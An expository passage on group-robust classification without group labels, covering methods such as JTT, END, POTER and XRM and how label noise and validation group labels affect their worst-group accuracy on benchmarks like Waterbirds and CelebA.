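An image can also have a fairly low loss even when its bird is hard to recognize. With the half-hidden bird on open water, the background makes up for how little of the bird is visible. Such images are a particular problem because a network can fit them more easily by learning about water than by learning about birds.

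Fazla and Hashemi found the same effect in EL2N, a standard difficulty score that measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. They computed it for Waterbirds images with and without their backgrounds, and the scores changed considerably. A common bird could get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one just because of its background.

### Scoring the bird and the background separately

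Fazla and Hashemi's remedy is to give each image two scores, one for each kind of difficulty, without using group labels. They train two networks in turn:

1. Train a spurious model $f_s$ for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give every image *i* the weight

$$\lambda_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}_j \ell_j}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its current loss. An image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets less than 0.01. The model therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy.

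2. Average each image's loss over these epochs. This is its spurious score, which should be high if the background is unhelpful or misleading.

3. Freeze $f_s$ and train a core model $f_c$ with the loss

$$\ell\big(y,\; f_c(x)+\log f_s(x)\big).$$

4. Average the loss of $f_c$ alone over its training. This is the core score, which should be high if the bird is hard to recognise.

Adding $\log f_s(x)$ in the third step makes the combined prediction initially favor the label suggested by the background. Suppose $f_s$ gives that label a probability of 0.95. On an aligned image, the combined prediction already gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 before $f_c$ has learned anything, so the loss gives $f_c$ only a small gradient. On a conflicting image, the odds start at 19 to 1 against the correct label, and $f_c$ has to overcome them with evidence from the bird.

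To check the separation, Fazla and Hashemi trained other networks on the birds alone and the backgrounds alone, and compared those networks' difficulty scores with the spurious and core scores. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional lists of numbers. The spurious score had a similarity of 0.82 to the background scores and 0.57 to the bird scores. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers can easily have a similarity of about one half, so the 0.57 is only weak evidence that the spurious score also reflects the birds. When they trained the spurious model with generalised cross entropy, as in Learning from Failure, the best separation they got was 0.77 for the backgrounds and 0.64 for the birds. Among the 100 images with the highest core scores, the core score had a similarity of 0.92 to the bird scores.

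The algorithm uses the scores to choose a small training set. It first selects from the images with high spurious scores, then uses the core score to fill the remaining places with images that have low spurious scores. For a smaller training set it takes birds of every difficulty, and for a larger one it prefers easy birds. Unlike JTT, it can therefore leave out aligned images with hard birds.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM on the full data and on a selected tenth of it. In MetaShift, the task is to classify photographs as cats or dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the setting is indoor or outdoor. In UrbanCars-B, the task is to classify the type of car, and the spurious attribute is the type of background.

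| Dataset | All data, classes balanced | All data, groups balanced (needs group labels) | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.7% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

These are large gains, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. But they don't show how much the core score contributed, because the selection also changes the balance of the groups. Another of Fazla and Hashemi's experiments isolates it better. They used the true group labels to select the conflicting images, and then chose the aligned images either by core score or at random:

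| Dataset | Aligned images chosen by core score | Aligned images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| UrbanCars-B | 85.2% | 84.0% |

The core score seems to have helped on the coloured digits and perhaps on MetaShift, where results varied by several points between runs. It made little difference on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds, most of the benefit apparently came from finding the conflicting images and leaving out most of the aligned ones.

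The size of the selection matters for the same reason. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, twice the number of conflicting ones, so a selection that included them all would be half conflicting. When Fazla and Hashemi selected 40% of the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 88.6%, and at 60% it was 83.5%. On MetaShift, 40% worked best. They leave the size to the user, who would have to know roughly how common conflicting examples are to choose well.

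The method also doesn't solve the problem of equally hard features, because its first model, $f_s$, still has to learn the spurious feature before the core feature. If $f_s$ learned both, the head start would include evidence from the bird, and training would put less pressure on $f_c$ to learn about birds.

### Do the benchmarks favour easy spurious features?

Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual datasets hide this weakness because their spurious features are much simpler than their core features. On Waterbirds, coloured digits and the usual Domino images, they found that networks relied heavily on the spurious feature early in training, as they did on parity data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* supports part of this argument. Its models relied almost exclusively on the spurious feature when it was simple, such as the opacity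 of a watermark on photographs of faces.

The claim fits image datasets better than text datasets. Qiu and colleagues found that the methods recovered the annotated groups poorly on real text datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments. They note that the two features are entangled in these datasets, since removing a negative word can change a sentence's meaning, and that even human annotators find some labels ambiguous.

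The way researchers choose benchmarks may favour easy spurious features. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) counts a benchmark as valid only if ERM does much worse on some groups than on others. This is sensible, because otherwise there would be nothing to correct. But ERM fails most clearly when the spurious feature is easy, so the requirement tends to select datasets on which an early-stopped reference model works well.

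Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that harder spurious features do enough damage to matter. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning of the core feature, and the trucks and cars in the hard Domino images still interfered with learning to tell cats from dogs.

### Measuring how much the spurious feature matters

Bell and colleagues propose a statistic, *K*, for how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task. They train the same type of network twice, once by ERM and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels of the worst group in the test set:

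$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

For a single image, if the reweighted model gave the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gave it 0.2, the log ratio would be log 4, or about 1.4. *K* is zero if reweighting makes no difference and negative if it makes the predictions worse. Some of the values are:

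| Dataset | Type of data | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Faces | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on backgrounds | 1.32 |
| CivilComments | Online comments | 1.00 |
| Coloured digits | Handwritten digits | 0.80 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs | −0.15 |
| NICO++ | Objects, plants and animals in six contexts | −0.47 |

The values for the two text datasets aren't comparable with the others, because Bell and colleagues used a different type of network for them.

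*K* depends on how often the attribute and label occur together, how easy the attribute is to learn, and how hard the label is to learn. Bell and colleagues checked this by altering Waterbirds without changing how often each bird appeared on each background. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered *K*, and adding noise to the birds raised it. This supports the view that the relative difficulty of the two features matters as well as the strength of their association. But a high *K* alone doesn't show which factor is responsible, so the values for CelebA and Waterbirds are consistent with Qiu and colleagues' claim but don't prove it.

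### A winner on one benchmark can fail on another

If benchmarks differ this much, a method that works well on one may not work well on another. Bell and colleagues examined published results for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a collection of benchmarks for models that do badly on some groups. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

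That method was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer of a network on group-balanced data. DFR needs group labels, so its failure isn't direct evidence about inferring groups from errors. But it does show that a high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will work on data with a different kind of difficulty. The top rank on Waterbirds is also unstable, since another method, LISA, came first when Bell and colleagues repeated the experiments.

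They suggest that developers calculate *K* for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. In their test on eight datasets, this changed worst-group accuracy by between −3.6 and +2.2 points compared with always using group DRO, the method with the best average across the benchmarks. The advice is also hard to follow for the developers who most need error-based methods, because calculating *K* requires group labels.

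## What happens when some labels are wrong?

The loss on an image depends on its label as well as on the bird and the background, and labels are often wrong, a problem researchers call *label noise*. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, cite checks of two well-known datasets that found errors in 30% of a random sample from one and in up to 37% of the annotations in the other. Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled birds, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. JTT, EIIL and Learning from Failure all compare a reference model's prediction with the label in the dataset and take a disagreement as a sign that the spurious feature fails on that example, but the two may also disagree because the label is wrong.

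### Why a mislabelled example looks like a conflicting one

Networks tend to learn mislabelled examples and examples that conflict with the spurious feature late, because both contradict a pattern that most of the data support. Nam and colleagues noted this parallel when they cited work on how networks memorise random labels. But Ahn and Yun (2022) point out in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* that methods for label noise reduce the influence of hard examples, while debiasing methods increase it.

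The table below shows three of the invented waterbird images from the two-part model and what happens if someone mislabels them. A positive score favours "waterbird". Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, from 0 to 1 bit.

| Image of a waterbird | Score | Loss if labelled "waterbird" | Loss if labelled "landbird" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, open water | +2.5 | 0.08 | 2.58 | 0.39 |
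| Clear bird, forest | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Half-hidden bird, forest | −2.2 | 2.31 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The clear bird on open water is the easiest image of the three. But if someone mislabels it "landbird", its loss is higher than that of either correctly labeled forest image. A method that selects high-loss examples will pick such mistakes first.

A reference model that uses only the background cannot distinguish a waterbird in a forest from a landbird in a forest that someone mislabelled "waterbird". It predicts "landbird" for both, and both have the label "waterbird". Separating them requires information about the bird itself, which the ideal reference model for JTT lacks.

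### How wrong labels fill the error set

Suppose that there are two classes, that a share *m* of the examples conflict with the spurious feature, and that each label is wrong with probability *r*. A reference model that uses only the spurious feature then sorts the data like this:

| Example | Label | Share of the data | In the error set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | right | (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) | no |
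| Aligned | wrong | (1 − *m*)*r* | yes |
| Conflicting | right | *m*(1 − *r*) | yes |
| Conflicting | wrong | *mr* | no |

The share of the error set that really is conflicting and correctly labelled is therefore

$$\frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r)+(1-m)r}.$$

Half of the error set is mislabelled when *r* = *m*. In Waterbirds, *m* is 5%, so a flip rate of 5% is enough. The rarest group, waterbirds on land, is affected much more than this average suggests. At a flip rate of 10%, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird" and grouped with the roughly 50 waterbirds on land that keep their correct label.

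| Flip rate *r* | Correctly labelled share of the error set | Same, errors labelled "waterbird" | Same, errors labelled "landbird" | Copies at which wrong labels outweigh right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 13% | 61% | 9 |
| 20% | 17% | 6% | 41% | 4 |
| 30% | 11% | 4% | 29% | 2.3 |

The last column concerns the aligned images only. JTT multiplies the weight of each error by λ, so among the aligned images the wrong labels have a total weight proportional to λ*r* and the right ones a total proportional to 1 − *r*. The wrong labels outweigh the right ones once

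$$\lambda > \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

If each error is copied 50 times, a flip rate of 2% is enough for most of the weight on landbirds on land to carry the label "waterbird". Most of the weight on waterbirds on land also carries that label, so the best rule for the second model is to reverse the usual link between background and label and answer "waterbird" whenever the background is land.

More classes make the method less fragile. If there are *K* classes and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other *K* − 1, the correct label remains the most heavily weighted until λ exceeds (*K* − 1)(1 − *r*)/*r*. For ten digits and a flip rate of 10%, this threshold is 81 copies, compared with 9 for two classes.

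### What added noise did to JTT

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA for *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*. They compared several methods, including their own, END, and SSA, which predicts missing group labels from a small annotated set. The figures are worst-group accuracies at each flip rate:

| Method | Waterbirds: 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA: 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
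|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

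ERM's performance hardly changes, but JTT's gets much worse. Even JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds falls to 13.5% at a flip rate of 20%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that always predicted the opposite of what the background suggests would score about 5% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the final model had probably learned something close to that rule.

However, the calculation predicts the collapse at too low a noise level. Oh and colleagues added 50 copies of each error, so the collapse should already have been complete at 10% label noise, but JTT still reached 56.5%. On CelebA at 20% noise, the standard deviation across runs was 36 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not.

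With some labels wrong, Learning from Failure still worked on Waterbirds but failed immediately on CelebA. Its parameter *q* was only 0.001 in these experiments, so its biased network trained with nearly ordinary cross entropy, and the results may understate how well the method can work.

Label errors also hurt methods that are given the true groups. Jo and colleagues report that group DRO fell from 90.6% on clean Waterbirds labels to 72.9% at a flip rate of 10% and 52.2% at 30%. If one builds the groups from the background and the given label, only 13% of the group "waterbirds on land" are actually waterbirds at a flip rate of 10%, and group DRO concentrates on that group.

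Ahn and Yun's experiments partly fit the prediction about more classes. On coloured digits with ten classes, 1% conflicting images and 10% noise, JTT reached 63.2% on test images without the spurious link, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training, 29.9% for Learning from Failure and 24.5% for EIIL. But on photographs with ten classes and artificial corruptions, JTT did slightly worse than ordinary training, so having many classes isn't enough by itself. Ahn and Yun chose the settings on validation data with the same noise and bias as the training data, which is a harder test than tuning on clean labels.

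### Why a noise-robust loss does not help

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that every mislabelled example still enters the error set when the reference model is trained with a loss that resists wrong labels. Such a model predicts the right labels for these examples, and those predictions count as errors because they differ from the labels in the dataset.

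The calculation above assumed that wrong labels do not influence the reference model. An ordinary network that trains for long enough will memorise some of the wrong labels, which keeps those examples out of the error set, although it also memorises conflicting examples. A robust loss prevents the network from memorising wrong labels, so it can make the error set worse by leaving the mislabelled examples in it.

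They tested the idea with RAD, which collects the examples that a heavily regularised last layer misclassifies and gives them extra weight when it retrains that layer. On CelebA with 10% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with a robust loss in the first step and 81.8% without it. With 20% flipped, it was 46.5% with the robust loss and 0% without it. On two-class coloured digits with 20% noise, the robust loss lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 47.2%. With clean labels, the robust loss lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

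### Removing outliers from the error set

*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) looked for labels that annotators had accidentally got wrong in MultiNLI and FEVER. FEVER pairs claims with evidence, and the label is whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the claim.

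Their method runs the first stage of JTT and then measures how far each example lies from the average of its labelled class in the network's last hidden layer. The distance accounts for how much the class varies in each direction. If a misclassified example lies unusually far away, the method keeps it in the training set but doesn't add the extra copies that JTT would.

The outliers did contain more annotation errors than the other examples. In samples of 100, Chen and colleagues found 24 errors among the FEVER outliers and 1 among the other examples. For MultiNLI, they found 10 and 4. In one FEVER example, a song was dated 1968 in the claim and 1998 in the evidence, but the annotator had marked the claim as supported. Still, about three quarters of the FEVER outliers and nine tenths of the MultiNLI outliers had correct labels.

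| Method | FEVER: average | FEVER: worst group | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| JTT | 86.8% | 50.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% | 77.3% |

Removing outliers improved performance on the worst group in MultiNLI and average performance on FEVER, and barely hurt it elsewhere. Fewer wrong labels may not explain the gains. Nearly all the outliers came from the classes "supported" and "entailment", but the MultiNLI group that improved, neutral pairs with a negation word, lost almost no examples. The experiments are also a mild test of the harm from wrong labels, because Chen and colleagues used at most four copies of each misclassified example and added no label noise.

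### Choosing uncertain examples instead of errors

END, short for *entropy-based debiasing*, selects the examples on which the reference model is most uncertain. For two classes, with a probability *p* for one of them, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest at *p* = 0.5. The formula doesn't contain the label, so mislabelling the clear bird on open water doesn't change its entropy of 0.39. The clear bird in the forest has an entropy of 0.96 because the bird and the background suggest different classes, and END would select it.

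The half-hidden bird in the forest is also a conflicting example, but its entropy is low because the model is confidently wrong. A reference model that used only the background would be just as confident about every conflicting image as about the aligned ones. So END needs a reference model that has learned something about birds, whereas JTT works best with one that hasn't.

Oh and colleagues analyse a linear model with many independent features, each of which helps predict the label. They prove that if a fraction *r* of all labels are wrong, at most a fraction *r* of the most uncertain examples are mislabelled. But if one selects the examples with the highest error, and selects less than a fraction *r* of the data, almost all of them are mislabelled. With 10% noise, for instance, nearly all of the 5% of examples with the highest error would be mislabelled.

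The setting favours this conclusion because, with so many features, the model predicts nearly every true label and makes few genuine mistakes. The theorem also doesn't separate core features from spurious ones. It shows that uncertain examples have few of the features typical of their class, but the missing features could be core, as with an oddly shaped duck, or spurious, as with a duck in a forest.

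A network can memorise wrong labels, and its uncertainty about those examples rises as it does. END therefore trains its reference model with the mean absolute error, 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This is twice the generalised cross entropy with *q* = 1. END also penalises overconfident predictions and averages over several versions of the network, which makes the entropies it uses to measure uncertainty more reliable. It then trains the final model with extra copies of the most uncertain examples.

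At a flip rate of 30% on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the examples that END selected came from the two conflicting groups, which make up 5% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 71.6% with neither the robust loss nor the penalty. Using both raised it to 81.8%, but using only the robust loss lowered it to 57.0%, and using only the penalty lowered it to 45.9%.

With clean labels, END scores about 2 points lower than JTT on Waterbirds and no lower on CelebA. It scores 8 to 10 points lower on Waterbirds than newer methods that retrain only the last layer, which reach 91% to 93%.

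*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) casts some doubt on the premise. In photographs of skin lesions, entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labelled images but stayed high for mislabelled ones. So high entropy can be a sign of a wrong label when nothing stops the network from memorising. But the paper found that entropy alone could not reliably separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that were hard to learn.

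Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, also uses entropy. It first trains a reference model only on examples with low losses, which should be aligned and correctly labelled. It then draws training examples in proportion to their entropy and trains the final model on them with a noise-robust loss. DENEB scored 91.8% on the coloured digits, compared with 63.2% for JTT. On real photographs, its gains over ordinary training were smaller, at about 8 points for recognising actions and 4 for classifying faces.

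### Correcting the labels first

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before looking for errors. They take a network trained on clean labels and use its *embedding*, the list of numbers it passes to its last layer. They then give each example the label that most of its *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding have.

If all the neighbours belong to the same true class and 30% of their labels are wrong, a vote among 5 neighbours gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. With 21 neighbours, the figure is under 3%. Noisier data therefore need a larger *k*. Stromberg and colleagues also found this in their experiments.

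They combined the vote with RAD and with SELF, a method from LaBonte and colleagues that retrains the last layer on the examples with the largest errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Its last row comes from Jo and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with noise throughout training, including the training of the network that produces the embedding.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
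|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after the vote | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF after the vote | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| RAD after the vote, noise throughout | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |

SELF's accuracy collapses first as label noise increases, as expected of a method that keeps only the largest errors. The vote restores most of the accuracy, but much of its success depends on an embedding learned from clean labels. When noisy labels are used throughout, END does clearly better than the vote at a flip rate of 30% (81.8% versus 68.9%), although the figures come from different experiments.

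The clean column doesn't show how much harm the vote does when the labels are already correct. Stromberg and colleagues fixed *k* at 1 for that column, which presumably leaves every label unchanged because an image is its own nearest neighbour. A developer who suspected noise would choose a larger *k*, and a waterbird surrounded by landbirds in the embedding would then lose its correct label. This error is less likely in the Waterbirds experiment because Stromberg and colleagues applied the vote to validation images, where half of the waterbirds are on land.

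Jo and colleagues tested a harder case in which only the conflicting groups had wrong labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the vote fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the flip rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, a vote within the group replaces the remaining correct ones. On CelebA, where only blond men had wrong labels, worst-group accuracy fell less, from 79.4% to 63.7%.

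### Telling mislabelled examples from rare ones

Cleaning the data with a standard noise filter before debiasing can remove conflicting examples along with mislabelled ones, because the filter also has trouble telling them apart. Ahn and Yun applied several such filters to coloured digits with nearly 5,000 wrong labels. The filters removed almost all of the mislabelled digits but also discarded many conflicting ones. When Ahn and Yun gave the conflicting digits 50 times their normal weight during filtering, the network learned them and the filters kept them. This weighting requires knowing which digits conflict, so they conclude that debiasing should come first and should not use the labels.

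Filters may also protect large groups better than small ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested noise-aware training on photographs with an artificial minority group that made up 30% of the data. They measured calibration, or how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration stayed stable for the larger group with up to about 25% of labels flipped, but even a little noise affected it for the smaller group.

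Kumar's blurring test has a similar problem. It looks for images that a network has memorised, and a network must memorise mislabelled images too, so with noisy data many of the false positives would probably teach the second model wrong answers. Kumar argues that giving extra weight to an aligned image by mistake does far less damage than missing a conflicting one, which is reasonable if the labels are right.

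*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating a detector's probabilities helped it distinguish rare-class examples from mislabelled ones. Rare groups are harder to protect than rare classes, because a detector has each example's class label but not its group.

Another option is to use a small set of examples with trusted labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each training example by its estimated effect on accuracy on that set. Flipping up to 40% of the labels outside the trusted set lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled examples from small groups got weights close to zero.

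Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, compares training images with trusted images from the conflicting groups. It calculates the cheapest way to turn the training data into the trusted set, where moving one image onto another costs more the further apart they are in an embedding. Each image *i* gets a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for a little more. Its training weight is then

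$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The comparison stays within each labelled class. A landbird on land with the wrong label "waterbird" is therefore compared with real waterbirds on land, and it gets a low weight if it looks different from them. The embedding has to represent the bird well for this to work, since the backgrounds are alike.

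With 30% of the labels flipped across all groups, POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. With 60% of the labels flipped in the conflicting groups only, it reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. It lost little accuracy on clean labels, scoring 90.9% on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO, and 71.0% on CivilComments, where the best competing method got 72.9%. POTER requires validation images with correct labels and known groups.

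## How much do the methods still depend on human group labels?

Like POTER, some other methods need validation examples with known groups. JTT and Learning from Failure use no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings for both by worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, a separate set of examples for comparing trained models. Calculating that accuracy requires knowing the group of every validation example.

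### Choosing settings without group labels

To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues chose the settings of three methods in two ways: by average accuracy on the validation set, which requires no group labels, and by worst-group accuracy. The resulting worst-group accuracies on test images were:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
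|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure's falls even more. All three methods end up below the 72.6% and 47.2% that the same study reports for ERM, although ERM's settings were also the ones that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues list results for four datasets in which neither ERM nor JTT had group labels for validation. ERM averaged 63.9% on the worst group and JTT 58.9%, so a developer without group labels might do better not to use JTT.

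Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing JTT's settings. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so classifying all of them correctly would raise average accuracy by less than a point. The settings that worked best for the worst group left JTT's average accuracy on CelebA 7.6 points below ERM's, so a developer who looked only at the average would reject them. Liu and colleagues found that choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise its training data.

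### How validation labels select the spurious feature

A reference model makes different mistakes at different points in training. On Waterbirds, it might at first prefer the more common class, then rely on the background, and finally recognise most of the birds. JTT doesn't specify which stage gives the right error set. The developer trains a final model from each candidate set and keeps the one that performs best on its worst-performing labelled group. Because the annotators defined those groups by background, the search favours a stopping point at which duplicating the misclassified examples makes the final model less reliant on the background.

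If the annotators had instead recorded whether each bird was flying, the same search could have led to a different stopping point and number of copies. Defining the spurious feature as "whatever the reference model relies on" is therefore incomplete for JTT, because the reference model yields several candidates and people choose among them through the validation labels.

This choice among 50 combinations of settings conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information. That is far too little to identify the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds, but it is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. In Lin and colleagues' example with shape and colour, the training data don't show which of the two features is legitimate. Validation groups can supply that answer, which helps explain how JTT can succeed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must already know about the spurious correlation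 to define the groups.

The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, a tenth of the usual set, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 photographs were enough.

However, the Waterbirds validation set makes this easier than usual, because half of its waterbirds are on land. If waterbirds are about as common in the validation set as in training, 119 images include roughly 14 waterbirds on land. With the training set's proportions, there would be one or two, and with two, the accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods under these harder conditions, with little data and the same strong spurious link in training and validation, and found that the shortage of minority examples made the choice of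 settings unreliable.

Recent work still uses group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to select the final version of every method it compares, including methods that do not need them in training. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists JTT, SPARE and two methods for retraining the last layer as still using group-labelled validation data. Published tables don't always make this clear. For example, *Let Samples Speak* marks JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds as a result without validation group labels.

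### XRM: two networks that reinforce each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to remove this dependence. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training image at random to one of two networks, the "twins". Each twin trains only on its own half, with equal weight on every class.
2. During training, let each twin also classify the images in the other half. If it confidently contradicts an image's label, change the label to its prediction with probability

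$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *p* is the probability the twin gives to its prediction.

3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Within each class, put the images that either twin misclassifies into one group and the rest into another, going by the original labels.
5. Train a new model on these groups, for example with group DRO.

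With two classes, the probability in step 2 is 2*p* − 1. It is zero when a twin gives both classes equal probability, and it grows with the twin's confidence. In the invented set of 100 photographs, suppose that both twins rely on the background and give the bird it suggests a probability of 0.95. Each of the 5 conflicting images has a 90% chance of getting the wrong label at each step. Once all 5 labels have changed, the background matches the label in all 100 images and the bird matches it in only 95. This makes the background the better predictor, so the twins rely on it even more.

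Splitting the data into random halves removes the need to stop early. A large network eventually memorises the waterbirds on land in its own half, but that doesn't help it much with those in the other half, so its mistakes there remain informative. On Waterbirds, groups based on an ordinary reference model's errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping, while XRM's groups led to 87% without early stopping. Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the separate halves and the changed labels are essential.

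Step 4 also works for validation images, so a developer can choose the settings of the final model by its accuracy on the worst *inferred* group. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the human-labelled test groups when group DRO used groups from three sources:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 66.6% |
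| XRM | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Human annotation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

XRM's groups averaged 80.4% and human-labeled groups 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for JTT without group labels. The same paper lists 79.8% for a stronger competitor, BAM, which also amplifies a network's bias and can work without group labels.

The near tie between XRM's groups and human groups also depends on group DRO. When Pezeshki and colleagues instead reweighted the groups to equal size, XRM's groups averaged 76.4% on these datasets and human groups averaged 78.7%. When they deleted examples to equalise the groups, the averages were 68.9% and 73.6%.

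### What replaces the labels in XRM

Formally, XRM's groups must satisfy the first of Lin and colleagues' conditions, which a developer can't check without already knowing the legitimate features. In practice, XRM replaces group labels with the assumption that what networks learn quickly is spurious, which is why it did worse than ERM on coloured digits when colour was the legitimate feature. The assumption enters through step 2, which treats a confident mistake on an unseen image as a sign of a spurious feature, and step 3, which treats more of these mistakes as better. Confident mistakes can also have other causes. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method for noisy data that also trains two networks on separate halves but treats such mistakes as signs of a wrong label.

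Human labels also helped to justify the rule in step 3. Pezeshki and colleagues showed that, on Waterbirds, settings with more changed labels led to higher worst-group accuracy, which they could measure only because the groups were known. A developer can use XRM without group labels but has to trust that the same relationship holds for other data.

XRM also doesn't determine whether the feature it finds is spurious. On CIFAR-10, which has no annotated groups, its twin networks did well on planes against blue skies and deer in green landscapes but misclassified less typical images. A person still has to decide whether a plane detector should be allowed to use the sky.

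### Blurring images after training

Kumar's blurring test also avoids the need to choose a stopping point, because it runs after the network has finished training. It needs no cut-off, because it only checks whether blurring an image changes the predicted label. On Waterbirds, the groups it found gave more than 80% of the improvement that the true groups gave.

If Kumar is right that the network follows a shared rule and memorises the exceptions, the test no longer depends on the network learning the spurious feature first, but it still assumes that the shared rule is based on that feature.

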